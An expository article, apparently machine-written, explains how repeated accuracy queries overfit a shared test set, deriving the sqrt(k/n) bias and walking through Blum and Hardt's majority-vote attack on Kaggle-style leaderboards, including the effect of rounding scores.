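# How repeated accuracy queries overfit a shared test set: the sqrt(k/n) bias and the attacks that reach it

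## Test sets, accuracy queries and what it means to overfit them

A test set, or holdout, is a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use only to score models. The score estimates how often a model would be right on new examples from the same source, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate is good if the model was chosen without any knowledge of the test set. But if a developer repeatedly checks the score and changes the model in response, the model may begin to fit the peculiarities of the test examples, so that its score rises while its accuracy on new data stays the same. This is usually called adaptive overfitting or overfitting to the holdout. How large the gap between score and accuracy can grow, given the number of rounds and the size of the test set, is a mathematical question, and most of the answer is now known.

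### The contest as a model case

Prediction contests are a clear example of this arrangement. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how the company Kaggle runs them. The organiser publishes a training set with labels and a test set without them. Each submission is a list of guessed labels, one per test example. Kaggle splits the test set into two parts. During the contest, it scores submissions on one part and ranks teams by their best submission so far on a public leaderboard. After the contest closes, it uses the other part to decide the final ranking, called the private leaderboard. In a contest on photo quality that Blum and Hardt studied, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, and Kaggle used 3,600 test examples for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one.

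Write n for the number of examples in the test set that produces the scores, so 3,600 in the photo contest. A model's test accuracy is the share of those n examples that it labels correctly. Its population accuracy is the probability that it labels a fresh example from the same source correctly. The bias is test accuracy minus population accuracy: a model that scores 83% on the public leaderboard and would get 80% of fresh examples right has a bias of three percentage points. The private leaderboard gives a cleaner estimate of population accuracy, because no team has had any feedback from that part of the data. ("The same source" matters here. A model can also do badly on new data because the world has changed since the organiser collected the examples, but that is a different problem.)

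In an accuracy query, an analyst submits a model, or just a list of labels, and learns its test accuracy. The number of queries is k. Under the standard holdout method, the organiser answers every query with the test accuracy, either exact or lightly rounded; Kaggle rounded to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt wrote. A query is adaptive if the choice of model depends on the answers to earlier queries, and non-adaptive otherwise. For example, a team that chooses a hundred models in advance and submits them all regardless of the scores makes a hundred non-adaptive queries, but if it uses earlier scores to decide what to build next, its queries are adaptive. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that an analyst who fixes every query in advance can still be adaptive at the last step, by building the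 final model from the answers.

This kind of overfitting happens without the developer ever seeing a test label, unlike the more familiar problem of leaked test data. When test examples leak into the training data with their labels, a model can memorise them and reach perfect accuracy on them while doing no better than guessing on anything else. The natural remedy is to find the leaked examples and remove them. In a contest there are no leaked examples to remove, because the organiser keeps the labels and returns only one number per submission, an average over all n examples. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, stresses that a team can do well on a leaderboard from this feedback alone, without even opening the training data.

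### Why one score is trustworthy

Suppose a developer fixes a model before the organiser draws the test set, and let p be its population accuracy. Each test example then behaves like the toss of a coin that lands "correct" with probability p. The variance of one toss is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Averaging n independent tosses divides the variance by n, so the standard deviation of the test accuracy is

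sqrt(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ 1/(2 sqrt(n)).

*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculates that the standard deviation of measured accuracy is at most one percentage point with 2,500 test examples and at most half a point with 10,000. With 10,000 examples, two standard deviations on either side give a margin of one point at about 95% confidence. Many popular benchmarks have test sets of roughly that size. MMLU, a much-quoted exam for language models, has 14,042 questions according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, so the standard deviation is at most 0.42 points. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many examples.

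The two-standard-deviation rule leans on the normal curve, which is only an approximation for any finite n. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, replaces it with a guarantee. In words: take n independent quantities, each between 0 and 1. The probability that their average lands ε or more away from its expected value shrinks exponentially as nε² grows. For a model fixed in advance this becomes

P(|test accuracy − population accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

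The factor of 2 is there because the score can be too high or too low. At n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the inequality gives a margin of 1.36 points, compared with about one from the normal curve. The margin is somewhat wider, but the inequality holds at every sample size and for every p.

### Many models fixed in advance

When several models are evaluated on the same test set, the best test accuracy tends to be too high, even if no model was adapted to earlier results. Each accuracy on its own is an unbiased estimate, but picking the highest favors models that got lucky. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a tournament by letting every candidate shoot once. Any given poor archer is unlikely to hit the bull's-eye, but with enough poor archers, one of them probably will and will be sent to the tournament.

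The union bound puts a limit on this luck. It is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events may be related. Let the events be "model 1's score is off by more than ε", "model 2's score is off by more than ε", and so on up to model k. Hoeffding's inequality covers each of them, and adding up gives

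P(at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²).

To find the margin that holds for all k models at once, except with some small probability δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ. Taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(2k/δ), and therefore

ε = sqrt(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

For a fixed δ, this error is of order sqrt(log k / n), so it grows slowly with the number of models k. At n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.0 points for a hundred and 3.0 points for a million. The guarantee covers all k models simultaneously, so it still holds for the highest-scoring one if a developer picks it after seeing the scores. Smith gives sqrt(log k / n) as the actual worst-case error for k non-adaptive queries, so the bound has the right order of growth.

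Solving for n instead shows that an organiser who collects ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²) test examples has enough. The number of fixed models that a test set can score reliably therefore grows exponentially with its size.

### The step that fails

It would be natural to blame the union bound for what goes wrong with adaptive queries, but the union bound holds for any events whatever. The faulty step is the one before it, where Hoeffding's inequality is supposed to cover each model separately. For a fixed model, "right on example 1", "right on example 2" and so on are independent events, and each has a probability equal to the population accuracy. Blum and Hardt write the adaptive case as

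f_t = A(f_1, R_1, ..., f_{t−1}, R_{t−1}),

where f_t is the t-th model, R_1 to R_{t−1} are the answers so far, and A is whatever method the analyst uses to decide what to submit next. The organiser computed those answers from the test labels. So f_t itself now depends on the test labels, and the organiser is about to score it against the same labels. Being right on example 1 need no longer have a probability equal to the population accuracy, and it need no longer be independent of being right on example 2. Without those two facts there is nothing to put into Hoeffding's inequality.

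A developer can overfit a test set of one example with two submissions. Suppose every label in the population, including the test label, is set by a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. The developer first submits the model "always 1" and learns the hidden label from its score. The developer then submits whichever of "always 1" and "always 0" matches that label. This second submission is certain to have 100% test accuracy, but its population accuracy is 50%. If the developer had committed to either model beforehand, its expected test accuracy would also have been 50%, so the bias comes entirely from using the label to choose between them.

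On a test set of thousands of examples, one score reveals much less about any single label, so one query does little damage. This depends on the queries being about accuracy. Smith gives an example in which the analyst may instead ask for the average over the data of any function with values between 0 and 1. The analyst chooses the first function so that the trailing digits of its average encode the entire data set. The second function equals 1 on exactly those data points and 0 everywhere else. Its average is 1 on the data and close to 0 in the population, so two queries produce nearly the largest error possible. Smith admits that the example looks contrived, and accuracy queries rule it out because each answer is just the number of correct labels divided by n. An analyst restricted to accuracy queries has to gather information a little at a time, so the amount of overfitting they can cause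 depends on the number of queries, k.

### Where the question came from

Statisticians had observed overfitting from data reuse long before anyone had a general theory of it. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a simulation that David Freedman published in 1983. Freedman fitted an equation to variables with no relation to the outcome, dropped those that looked insignificant, and refitted the equation to the rest. The second fit showed significant relationships where none existed. Later statistical work dealt with particular procedures of this sort, mostly with a single round of adaptation.

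Two papers introduced the general question in 2014, with many rounds and no restriction on how the analyst picks the next step: Hardt and Ullman (2014), *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, and Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, which was already circulating in 2014. The main motivation was false findings in the empirical sciences, where researchers choose new hypotheses after looking at old results on the same data. The tools came from differential privacy, the study of how to release statistics about a data set without exposing the individuals in it. They apply here because an analyst who learns little about the individual data points has little to overfit to. Hardt and Ullman thank Aaron Roth, a co-author of the other paper, for raising the issue at a workshop on differential privacy.

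In both papers, an analyst asks for the population averages of a sequence of functions, and someone holding n examples has to answer. Accuracy is one such average, where the function is 1 if the model labels an example correctly and 0 if it does not. Hardt and Ullman called contests an extreme example of adaptivity, and Dwork and colleagues took Kaggle's leaderboards as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting. The claim about Kaggle now looks too strong as a general one, because *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt took up the leaderboard as a problem in its own right in February 2015.

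With the standard holdout method, the bias is at most of order sqrt(log k / n) for k models fixed in advance, but it can be of order sqrt(k/n) for k adaptive accuracy queries. Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack reaches the second rate using only random guesses. Feldman and colleagues give a matching upper bound for accuracy queries, up to a logarithmic factor, but it does not cover the more permissive queries in Smith's example. Raising k from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the first rate by about 1.7 and the second by 10. For a given tolerance, doubling the test set at least squares the number of fixed models it can score reliably, but only doubles the number of adaptive queries it can answer reliably.

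An organiser who knows k beforehand gains little by splitting the test set into k pieces and answering each query from a fresh one. The split restores independence, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again, but each answer uses only n/k examples. By Smith's calculation, the worst error over all k answers is then of order sqrt(k log k / n), slightly worse than the rate for reusing the whole test set.

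## What one accuracy score reveals about the hidden labels

Every attack on a test set relies on the same small leak of information. An accuracy score is an average over all n labels, but knowing it slightly changes the odds on each one. We can show this by hand with a test set of four examples.

### Four hidden labels

Suppose a test set has four examples, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. An analyst who knows nothing about the labels tosses a coin for each and submits 1, 0, 0, 1. The organiser replies that three of the four are right. This reduces the possible labellings from 16 to four, each differing from the submission in one place: 0001, 1101, 1011 and 1000. Each guess is correct in three of these four labellings. The first label, for example, is 1 in all but 0001. The reply therefore raises the probability that any given guess is right from 1/2 to 3/4.

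A bad score is just as useful. If the organiser had replied that only one guess was right, the analyst could reverse all four, and each reversed guess would be right with probability 3/4. Only a score of exactly two leaves the odds on every label where they were. (Even that reply rules out ten of the 16 labellings, but the six that remain split evenly at each position.)

The edge of a guess at one hidden label is its probability of being right minus 1/2, the probability by chance. In the example the edge is 1/4, and the same reasoning works for any n. If a random submission has test accuracy α, then αn of its guesses are right. Because the analyst chose the guesses by tossing coins, every set of αn positions is equally likely to be the set of right ones. Each guess is therefore right with probability α, and its edge is α − 1/2. Feldman and colleagues prove this for every possible set of true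 labels, whether balanced or patterned, since the randomness comes entirely from the analyst's coin tosses.

The same lemma also shows that, given the scores, different random submissions' guesses on the same example are right or wrong independently of each other, because the analyst tossed new coins for each submission. Guesses within a single submission are not independent given its score. In the four-label case exactly one guess is wrong, so an analyst who learned that the first was wrong would know that the other three were right.

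### How large the edge usually is

Nobody scores 75% on thousands of examples by tossing coins. A random submission gets each label right with probability 1/2, so its score has mean 1/2 and standard deviation

σ = 1/(2 sqrt(n)).

For n = 4,000, the standard deviation is 0.79 percentage points. The distribution of scores is very close to normal at this size, so about two thirds of random submissions score between 49.2% and 50.8%.

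Now suppose the analyst keeps a submission only if it scored above 1/2, and let X be its score minus 1/2. Given that X is positive, its distribution is the right half of the normal curve, with the height doubled so that the total probability is still 1. This is called the half-normal distribution, and its mean is

E[X | X > 0] = ∫ x · 2/(σ sqrt(2π)) · exp(−x²/(2σ²)) dx, taken from 0 to infinity.

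The integral of x exp(−x²/(2σ²)) over that range is σ². The mean is therefore σ sqrt(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Substituting σ = 1/(2 sqrt(n)) gives

average edge ≈ 1/sqrt(2πn) ≈ 0.4/sqrt(n).

If a random submission scores above 1/2, each of its guesses is right with probability about 1/2 + 0.4/sqrt(n). The edge over chance is 0.63 percentage points for n = 4,000 and 0.4 points for n = 10,000. With 4,000 labels, about 2,025 guesses are right instead of the expected 2,000, but the analyst can't tell which ones. The formula is a large-n approximation, but it is close even for four labels, where a random submission's score differs from 1/2 by 0.19 on average and the formula gives 0.20.

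These are averages over submissions. An analyst who happens to score 51.5% has an edge of 1.5 points on every guess in that submission, while one who scores 50.1% has almost none. Rounding scores to five decimal places doesn't hide the exact number of correct guesses if the test set has fewer than 100,000 examples, because neighbouring scores then differ by more than 0.00001.

### Why the edge disappears on other data

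The organiser computes the score from only the n scored examples, so the score can change the odds only for guesses at those examples' labels. A guess at any other label still has a 50% chance of being right.

Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 hidden labels, of which the organiser used 4,000 for the public leaderboard. They note that the guesses at the other 8,000 labels stay unbiased random bits throughout the attack. In such a contest, a random submission that scores above 1/2 on the leaderboard has an expected accuracy of 50.63% on the public labels and 50% on the private ones. The analyst doesn't need to know which labels are public, because treating all 12,000 the same way still gives the edge on those 4,000.

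Fresh data behave like the 8,000. An analyst who has to submit a model rather than a list of labels can submit one that assigns a fixed random label to every possible input. Its population accuracy is almost exactly 50%, whatever its test score, so its whole edge on the test set is bias. The analyst has learned something about the organiser's labels but nothing about how inputs relate to labels, which is the only knowledge that would help on new examples.

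### Picking the best of k guesses

After scoring k random submissions, the obvious choice is the one with the highest score. Its expected gain over 1/2 is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This maximum has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for small k and compares approximations for larger k. It is 2.51σ for 100 draws and about 3.24σ for 1,000. With n = 10,000, σ is half a percentage point, so the best of 100 random submissions gains about 1.25 points and the best of 1,000 gains about 1.6.

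Ten times as many submissions added about a third of a point. The expected maximum is at most σ sqrt(2 ln k), which gives the slow sqrt(log k / n) rate for models fixed in advance. To gain five points this way on 10,000 examples, an analyst would need sqrt(2 ln k) to be at least 10, which requires at least e^50 submissions, or roughly 5 × 10^21.

For real models the gain is usually smaller still. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined a mistake in their own AutoML system, a program that tries many models automatically. The system scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score. On 513 data sets it appeared to beat two established competitors, winning 57.1% of the time. Zhang and Zhao then re-ran part of the comparison, choosing the model on separate validation data while still logging the candidates' test scores. Reporting the best test score had inflated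 accuracy by only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what σ sqrt(2 ln k) predicts. They explain that the candidates share the same test examples, so most of the noise cancels when their scores are compared. Real candidates tend to be right and wrong on the same examples, so a lucky draw of the test set raises all their scores together. Random submissions are also scored on shared examples, but the noise doesn't cancel because their guesses are unrelated.

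Even a bias this small can matter in a close comparison. In the re-run, the system's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and Zhang and Zhao attribute 4.8 points of that fall to the selection rule. Most of the rest came from the extra computing time their system had been taking.

### Why one adaptive step is enough

Picking the best submission discards nearly all the information the organiser has revealed, because the other k − 1 scored submissions also contain information about the labels. In the earlier case of four hidden labels, suppose that three random submissions each score three out of four. Each guess in any one submission is right with probability 3/4. Taking the majority of the three guesses for each example raises that probability to 27/32, or 84%, because the majority is wrong only where at least two submissions made their one mistake on the same example.

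The tiny edges on a large test set add up in the same way. Among k independent guesses at one label, each with edge ε, the number of right guesses exceeds k/2 by kε on average. Chance moves that number up or down by about sqrt(k)/2. The surplus grows in proportion to k and the noise only in proportion to sqrt(k), so an edge too small to detect in one guess becomes detectable over many. Blum and Hardt's attack, which takes a majority vote on each label among the submissions that scored above 1/2, reaches a test accuracy of about 57% with 1,000 scores on 10,000 examples. Smith gives a more cautious 55% for the same ratio of k to n. These gains of about 7 and 5 points over chance are much larger than the 1.6 points from picking the best submission. With only ten scores, the two methods perform about equally, each gaining between 0.7 and 0.8 points.

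The analyst doesn't need to react to scores along the way. All k submissions are coin tosses that the analyst could have written down before the contest opened, and only the final vote depends on the scores.

The guarantee for models fixed in advance doesn't cover the vote, because the vote is usually a new labelling that wasn't among the k submissions. Which labelling it is depends on which submissions scored above 1/2, and there are 2^k possible patterns, too many for a union bound over k models to cover. Picking the best submission also depends on the answers, but the union bound covers the result because it is always one of the original k.

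Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, count rounds of adaptivity. A round is a batch of queries that the analyst chooses without seeing any answers from the same batch. Non-adaptive queries take one round, k random submissions followed by a vote take two, and an analyst who reconsiders after every answer may take k. With one round, the worst error over k queries is of order sqrt(log k / n). With two, it is of order sqrt(k/n), and more rounds do not raise that order, provided the organiser reports the answers to a suitable precision.

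More rounds can still make more of the answers inaccurate. In a two-round simulation by Liu and colleagues, an analyst measured how strongly each of 400 attributes correlated with a label, then used all 400 results to build one final query, which had a large error. In a second simulation, with 400 rounds, most of the queries had large errors. An organiser who checked the first k scores of a two-round attack would find nothing wrong, since each is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy of a random guess.

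*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar view of the single adaptive step in tests where the organiser blurs the answers. The analyst knows how k random features correlate with a random label, then asks one adaptive query chosen to make the error as large as possible. With 5,000 examples and Gaussian noise added to the answers, this query produced an error within a factor of 2.5 of the largest the paper's theory allows, even at k = 50,000. With a more elaborate way of blurring the answers, the error fell well short of the theoretical limit, but attacks with several adaptive queries did about equally well.

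An analyst can also take this one step in good faith. In an example that Smith borrows from Dwork and colleagues, the analyst has a table of yes-or-no features and wants to predict a label. The analyst checks how often each feature agrees with the label, keeps those that agree more than half the time, and predicts the label by their majority vote. If the features are coin tosses, each one is a random submission and the resulting classifier is the majority vote described above. David Freedman's 1983 simulation had the same structure, which Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) calls "inference after selection". Neither the standard significance test nor the test accuracy of the majority vote corrects for this selection.

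## Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack, step by step

The majority-vote attack uses the scores of k random guesses to build a labelling that does well on the test set but no better than chance on other data. Blum and Hardt introduced it in 2015 as the "boosting attack". They saw it as both something a contestant might do and a way to assess how well a reporting rule keeps a leaderboard accurate.

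### The four steps

Blum and Hardt work with loss, the share of test examples that a submission gets wrong, so a loss of 1/2 or less means a test accuracy of 1/2 or more. The organiser holds n hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and the analyst proceeds as follows.

1. Draw k lists of n labels, u_1 to u_k, by tossing a fair coin for every entry.
2. Submit each list and record its loss, l_1 to l_k.
3. Keep the lists with l_i ≤ 1/2, which are those with a test accuracy of at least 1/2, and discard the others.
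4. At each test example, take the label that most of the kept lists assign to it. The result, u*, is the final submission.

With n = 4,000 and k = 400, this takes 1.6 million coin tosses, which a laptop can simulate in a moment. The third step keeps about 200 of the lists. Getting the score of u* takes one more query.

Ties are harmless. With a test set of this size, only about 1.3% of random lists score exactly 1/2, and those lists do no better than chance, so it hardly matters whether the analyst keeps them. In the last step, the 200 votes split evenly on between 5% and 6% of the examples, and the analyst can toss a coin for each of those.

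The name "boosting" comes from a family of learning methods that combine many weak predictors, each slightly better than chance, into a strong one. A boosting algorithm sees the labels, and after each round it puts more weight on the examples it got wrong. Feldman and colleagues point out that an analyst with a hidden test set cannot reweight examples but can choose which predictors to submit. Predictors that guess by coin toss are convenient because their errors are independent.

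### The theorem

Blum and Hardt's Theorem 5.1 allows for an organiser who reports slightly inexact scores. Suppose every reported loss is within 1/sqrt(n) of the true one. Then with probability 2/3,

loss of u* ≤ 1/2 − Ω(sqrt(k/n)),

so the test accuracy of u* is at least 1/2 + Ω(sqrt(k/n)). The symbol Ω means "at least some positive constant times", and the theorem leaves the constant open.

It also sets no limit on k, though one is needed because no submission can beat chance by more than 1/2. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) restates the result with the condition k ≤ n and a success probability of 1/3.

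A corollary applies the theorem to Kaggle's leaderboard error, which is the largest gap at any time between the best displayed score and the population accuracy of the best submission so far. Every submission in the attack consists of coin tosses or a vote among coin tosses, so its population accuracy is 50%. Once the analyst submits u*, the best displayed score is therefore too high by u*'s entire gain over 50%. If Kaggle rounds scores no more coarsely than 1/sqrt(n), its leaderboard error is at least of order sqrt(k/n), again with probability 2/3.

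Blum and Hardt remark that the theorem follows from a standard boosting argument, but they do not prove it. The argument is short, and writing it out also gives the missing constant.

### Counting the votes at one label

With n = 4,000 and k = 400 again, about 200 kept lists vote on the label of each test example. Each list is right with probability 50.63% on average, because a random list that scored above 1/2 beats 1/2 by an average of 0.4/sqrt(n). The expected number of right votes is therefore 101.26 out of 200, with a standard deviation of about 7.07, the same as for 200 coin tosses. The surplus of 1.26 votes over half is 0.178 standard deviations. A normal variable whose mean is 0.178 standard deviations above the halfway mark exceeds that mark 57.1% of the time, so the majority is right with probability 57.1%.

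For general n and k, count a right vote as +1 and a wrong vote as −1. The mean of one vote is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong:

(1/2 + 0.4/sqrt(n)) − (1/2 − 0.4/sqrt(n)) = 0.8/sqrt(n).

The exact coefficient is sqrt(2/π), or 0.798. The variance of one vote is almost exactly 1. Votes from different lists are independent given the scores, so the sum of k/2 votes has

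mean = (k/2) · sqrt(2/(πn)) and standard deviation = sqrt(k/2).

Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives sqrt(k/(πn)). By the central limit theorem the sum is close to normal, and the majority is right when the sum is positive. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x,

P(majority right at a given label) ≈ Φ(sqrt(k/(πn))).

Near zero, Φ(x) is close to the straight line 1/2 + x/sqrt(2π). Substituting x = sqrt(k/(πn)) turns this into

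P(majority right) ≈ 1/2 + 0.225 · sqrt(k/n),

where 0.225 is 1/(π · sqrt(2)). This is the rate in Blum and Hardt's theorem, now with its constant.

### From one label to the whole test set

The same calculation applies to every label, so Φ(sqrt(k/(πn))) is also the expected test accuracy of u*. The theorem is stronger because it guarantees high accuracy with a certain probability, which requires that the correct majorities not be concentrated in a few lucky runs.

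Given a list's score, the number of right guesses in that list is fixed, so a right guess at one label makes right guesses at the others slightly less likely. Likewise, a right majority vote at one label makes right majority votes at the others slightly less likely. Given the k scores, the standard deviation of the final accuracy is therefore at most 1/(2 sqrt(n)), the same bound as for a model fixed in advance. For n = 4,000, that is 0.79 points. Luck in the k scores adds a little more variation, and a single run with k = 400 should usually land within two points of 57%.

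The gain of 0.225 · sqrt(k/n) is large compared with this noise of 1/(2 sqrt(n)). Their ratio is 0.45 · sqrt(k), which doesn't depend on n and reaches 4.5 at 100 queries. With exact scores and at least 100 queries, the attack succeeds far more than two-thirds of the time.

### Using the low scores as well

In the third step the analyst discards half of the lists. The analyst could instead flip every label in a low-scoring list, which makes it as useful as a high-scoring one. The reference program for the attack in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) does this and takes the majority vote over all k lists.

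Each vote still has mean 0.8/sqrt(n), but there are now k votes instead of k/2. The mean of their sum, divided by its standard deviation, is sqrt(2k/(πn)), and

P(majority right) ≈ Φ(sqrt(2k/(πn))) ≈ 1/2 + 0.318 · sqrt(k/n).

The constant is exactly 1/π. For n = 4,000 and k = 400, the expected accuracy rises from 57% to 60%, or about 2,400 correct labels. Reversing the low scorers instead of discarding them replaces k with 2k in the formula, so it raises expected accuracy as much as doubling the number of queries would. To reach 60% on 4,000 examples, an analyst needs about 400 queries with reversing, compared with about 800 with discarding.

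All of these votes count equally, whether a list scored 50.1% or 52%. Feldman and colleagues improve on the attack by weighting each vote by its list's score.

### Where the square-root formula stops holding

The straight line in the last step of the derivation approximates Φ well only while k/n is small. For n = 4,000, the two compare as follows.

| Queries k | k/n | Low scorers discarded: Φ formula | Low scorers discarded: square-root formula | Low scorers reversed: Φ formula | Low scorers reversed: square-root formula |
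|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 53.6% | 53.6% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 61.1% | 61.3% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 71.4% | 72.5% | 78.8% | 81.8% |
| 16,000 | 4 | 87.0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 113.7% |

If the analyst discards the low scorers, the square-root formula is accurate to within half a percentage point up to about k = n/2. It is about a point too high at k = n and exceeds 100% beyond roughly k = 4.9n. If the analyst reverses the low scorers instead, the same errors appear at half as many queries. The Φ formula still holds when k is larger than n, because the votes remain independent given the scores. It requires at least a few dozen votes and a test set large enough for the edges to be small.

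In all these formulas, accuracy depends on k and n only through the ratio k/n, so if the organiser makes the test set ten times as large, the analyst needs ten times as many queries to reach the same accuracy.

### Hardt's proof

Two years after the original paper, Hardt wrote out a proof and changed two of the conditions. Reported losses must be within 1/(2 sqrt(n)) of the actual losses, half the error that Theorem 5.1 allows, and the analyst keeps only submissions with a reported loss below 1/2 − 1/sqrt(n). Every kept submission therefore beats chance by more than 1/(2 sqrt(n)), even with the reporting error.

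Some change of this kind was necessary because the theorem is false if the errors can be arbitrary. A random submission's score has a standard deviation of 1/(2 sqrt(n)), so an error of 1/sqrt(n) is two standard deviations. An organiser free to choose the errors could report about 95% of random submissions on the wrong side of 1/2 without breaking the condition in Theorem 5.1. The analyst would keep mostly submissions with accuracy below 1/2, and at k = n/10 the majority vote's accuracy would be near 45%. The theorem is reasonable for rounding, which never puts a worse submission ahead of a better one.

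Hardt's stricter cut-off provides this protection but reduces the bias. Only about 2.3% of random submissions have a loss below 1/2 − 1/sqrt(n), or about nine out of 400. With exact scores and n = 4,000, a majority vote of those nine still reaches about 54.5% accuracy, because each is nearly two points more accurate than chance. The bias still grows as sqrt(k/n), but with a constant of about 0.14 instead of 0.225.

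The attack succeeds if the reports are accurate enough and enough submissions pass the cut-off. Hardt gives each of these events a probability of at least 2/3, so both happen with probability at least 1/3.

Hardt analyzes the vote with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of a sum of independent variables can be from normal. With m kept lists, the error can be of order 1/sqrt(m). The last line of the argument has 1/sqrt(n) instead, which is too small when k is well below n. With the correct term, the argument would establish a gain only for k well above sqrt(n).

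The result still holds, because a more direct calculation avoids the error. If m is odd and each vote is right with probability 1/2, the majority is also right with probability 1/2 by symmetry, so there is nothing to subtract. Raising each vote's probability of being right by a small ε raises the majority's by about ε · sqrt(2m/π). With m = k/2 and ε = 0.4/sqrt(n), the increase is again 0.225 · sqrt(k/n).

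### The simulated contest

Blum and Hardt tried the attack in their simulated contest, with 4,000 public and 8,000 private labels, roughly the proportions of the photo-quality contest. They averaged the results over five repetitions. In one version the organiser rounded scores to the nearest 0.00001, as Kaggle did, and in another to the nearest 1/sqrt(4000), or about 0.0158.

With either rounding, plain scores put the final vote's error well below its true value of 1/2. On the 8,000 labels outside the leaderboard, the error of the same submission stayed close to 1/2. By the Φ formula, a contestant with 400 queries would show about 57% on the public leaderboard and, give or take half a point, 50% on the private one. (Blum and Hardt also tested their own reporting rule, the Ladder, which withholds scores that are not clear improvements, and it kept the bias much smaller.)

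During the contest, the public leaderboard would rank this contestant's randomly generated labels above honestly trained models with an accuracy of, say, 55%, though the contestant would not win a prize.

### Why rounding the scores hardly helps

According to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle's main precaution is to restrict how often a team may submit, which limits k. Kaggle also relies to some extent on limited numerical precision, but the attack needs very little precision because the analyst uses only whether each random submission scored above or below 1/2.

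A typical random score differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2 sqrt(n)). For n = 4,000 that is 0.0079, nearly 800 times Kaggle's rounding unit of 0.00001. Rounding begins to interfere when the unit is about as large as 1/sqrt(n), which gives Blum and Hardt's figure of n = 10^10, or ten billion examples. Between 100,000 and ten billion examples, five decimals are too few to give the exact number of right guesses but still usually show which side of 1/2 the score is on. With a trillion examples, practically every random submission would score 0.50000 after rounding, and the analyst would learn nothing.

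Rounding scores to the nearest 1/sqrt(n) still leaves enough information for the attack. For example, at n = 10,000, 1/sqrt(n) is one percentage point, so the organiser reports whole percentages. The standard deviation of a random submission's score is half a point. About 68% of random submissions score between 49.5% and 50.5%, and the organiser reports these as 50%. The organiser reports about another 16% as 51% or more.

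If the analyst still keeps every list reported at 50% or better, the majority vote after 1,000 queries is now right only about 53% of the time, because most of the kept lists have no edge on average. Keeping only the lists reported at 51% or more works better. About 160 lists (16%) qualify, with an average edge of 0.76 points, and their majority is right 57.6% of the time. With exact scores, the original rule gives an average edge of 0.4 points and a majority that is right 57.1% of the time.

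The attack does slightly better with rounded scores because the original rule includes lists that barely beat 1/2, which add almost as much noise to the vote as the better lists and much less signal. Rounding excludes these lists but adds no information, since an analyst with exact scores could apply the same cut-off at 50.5%.

Much coarser rounding does stop the attack in this form. If the organiser of the same 10,000-example contest rounds to the nearest five points, a random submission has to score below 47.5% or above 52.5% to be reported as anything but 50%. Those thresholds are five standard deviations from the mean, and fewer than one random submission in a million falls outside them. But honest contestants would no longer see most improvements of a point or two.

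The protection is also incomplete. Suppose the analyst is sure of 500 of the 10,000 labels and guesses the others at random. The expected score is then 52.5%, exactly on the boundary between rounding to 50% and rounding to 55%. The reported score therefore depends on how lucky the guesses are, and the analyst can again use it to separate better sets of guesses from worse ones.

### The same vote in good faith

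An analyst can do the same computation without bad intentions. In Smith's example, an analyst builds a classifier by letting yes-or-no features vote. If the features are pure noise, they are random submissions, and the resulting classifier is u*.

Smith reports that the classifier appears to be right 55% of the time when there are a tenth as many queries as examples, and 67% of the time when there are equally many. The Φ formula gives 57% and 71%. Smith does not derive the percentages, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but the difference is small compared with the error in the apparent accuracy.

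*Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the attack "overfitting by ensembling" because of this likeness to ordinary work. Ensembling means combining several models into one, often by a vote. Developers do it because it usually improves accuracy on new data too, which happens when the individual models have learned real patterns. Coin tosses contain no such patterns, but combining them by a vote still raises the test score.

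A variant by Dwork and colleagues, in an appendix to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, has an exact answer. The analyst has n data points with d attributes, all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The aim is to find a direction in which the data have a large average. The analyst checks whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative, and then combines all d attributes with equal weights and matching signs, scaled to length 1. In the population, the average in every direction is 0. In the sample, the expected average in the chosen direction is

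sqrt(2/π) · sqrt(d/n).

The reasoning is the same as for the votes. Each attribute's sample average has a standard deviation of 1/sqrt(n), so its absolute value is sqrt(2/(πn)) on average. Adding d of these and dividing by sqrt(d) gives sqrt(2d/(πn)). This corresponds to the version of the attack with reversal, because the analyst keeps attributes with negative sample averages and flips their sign. The expression matches the quantity inside Φ in that version's formula, with d in place of k.

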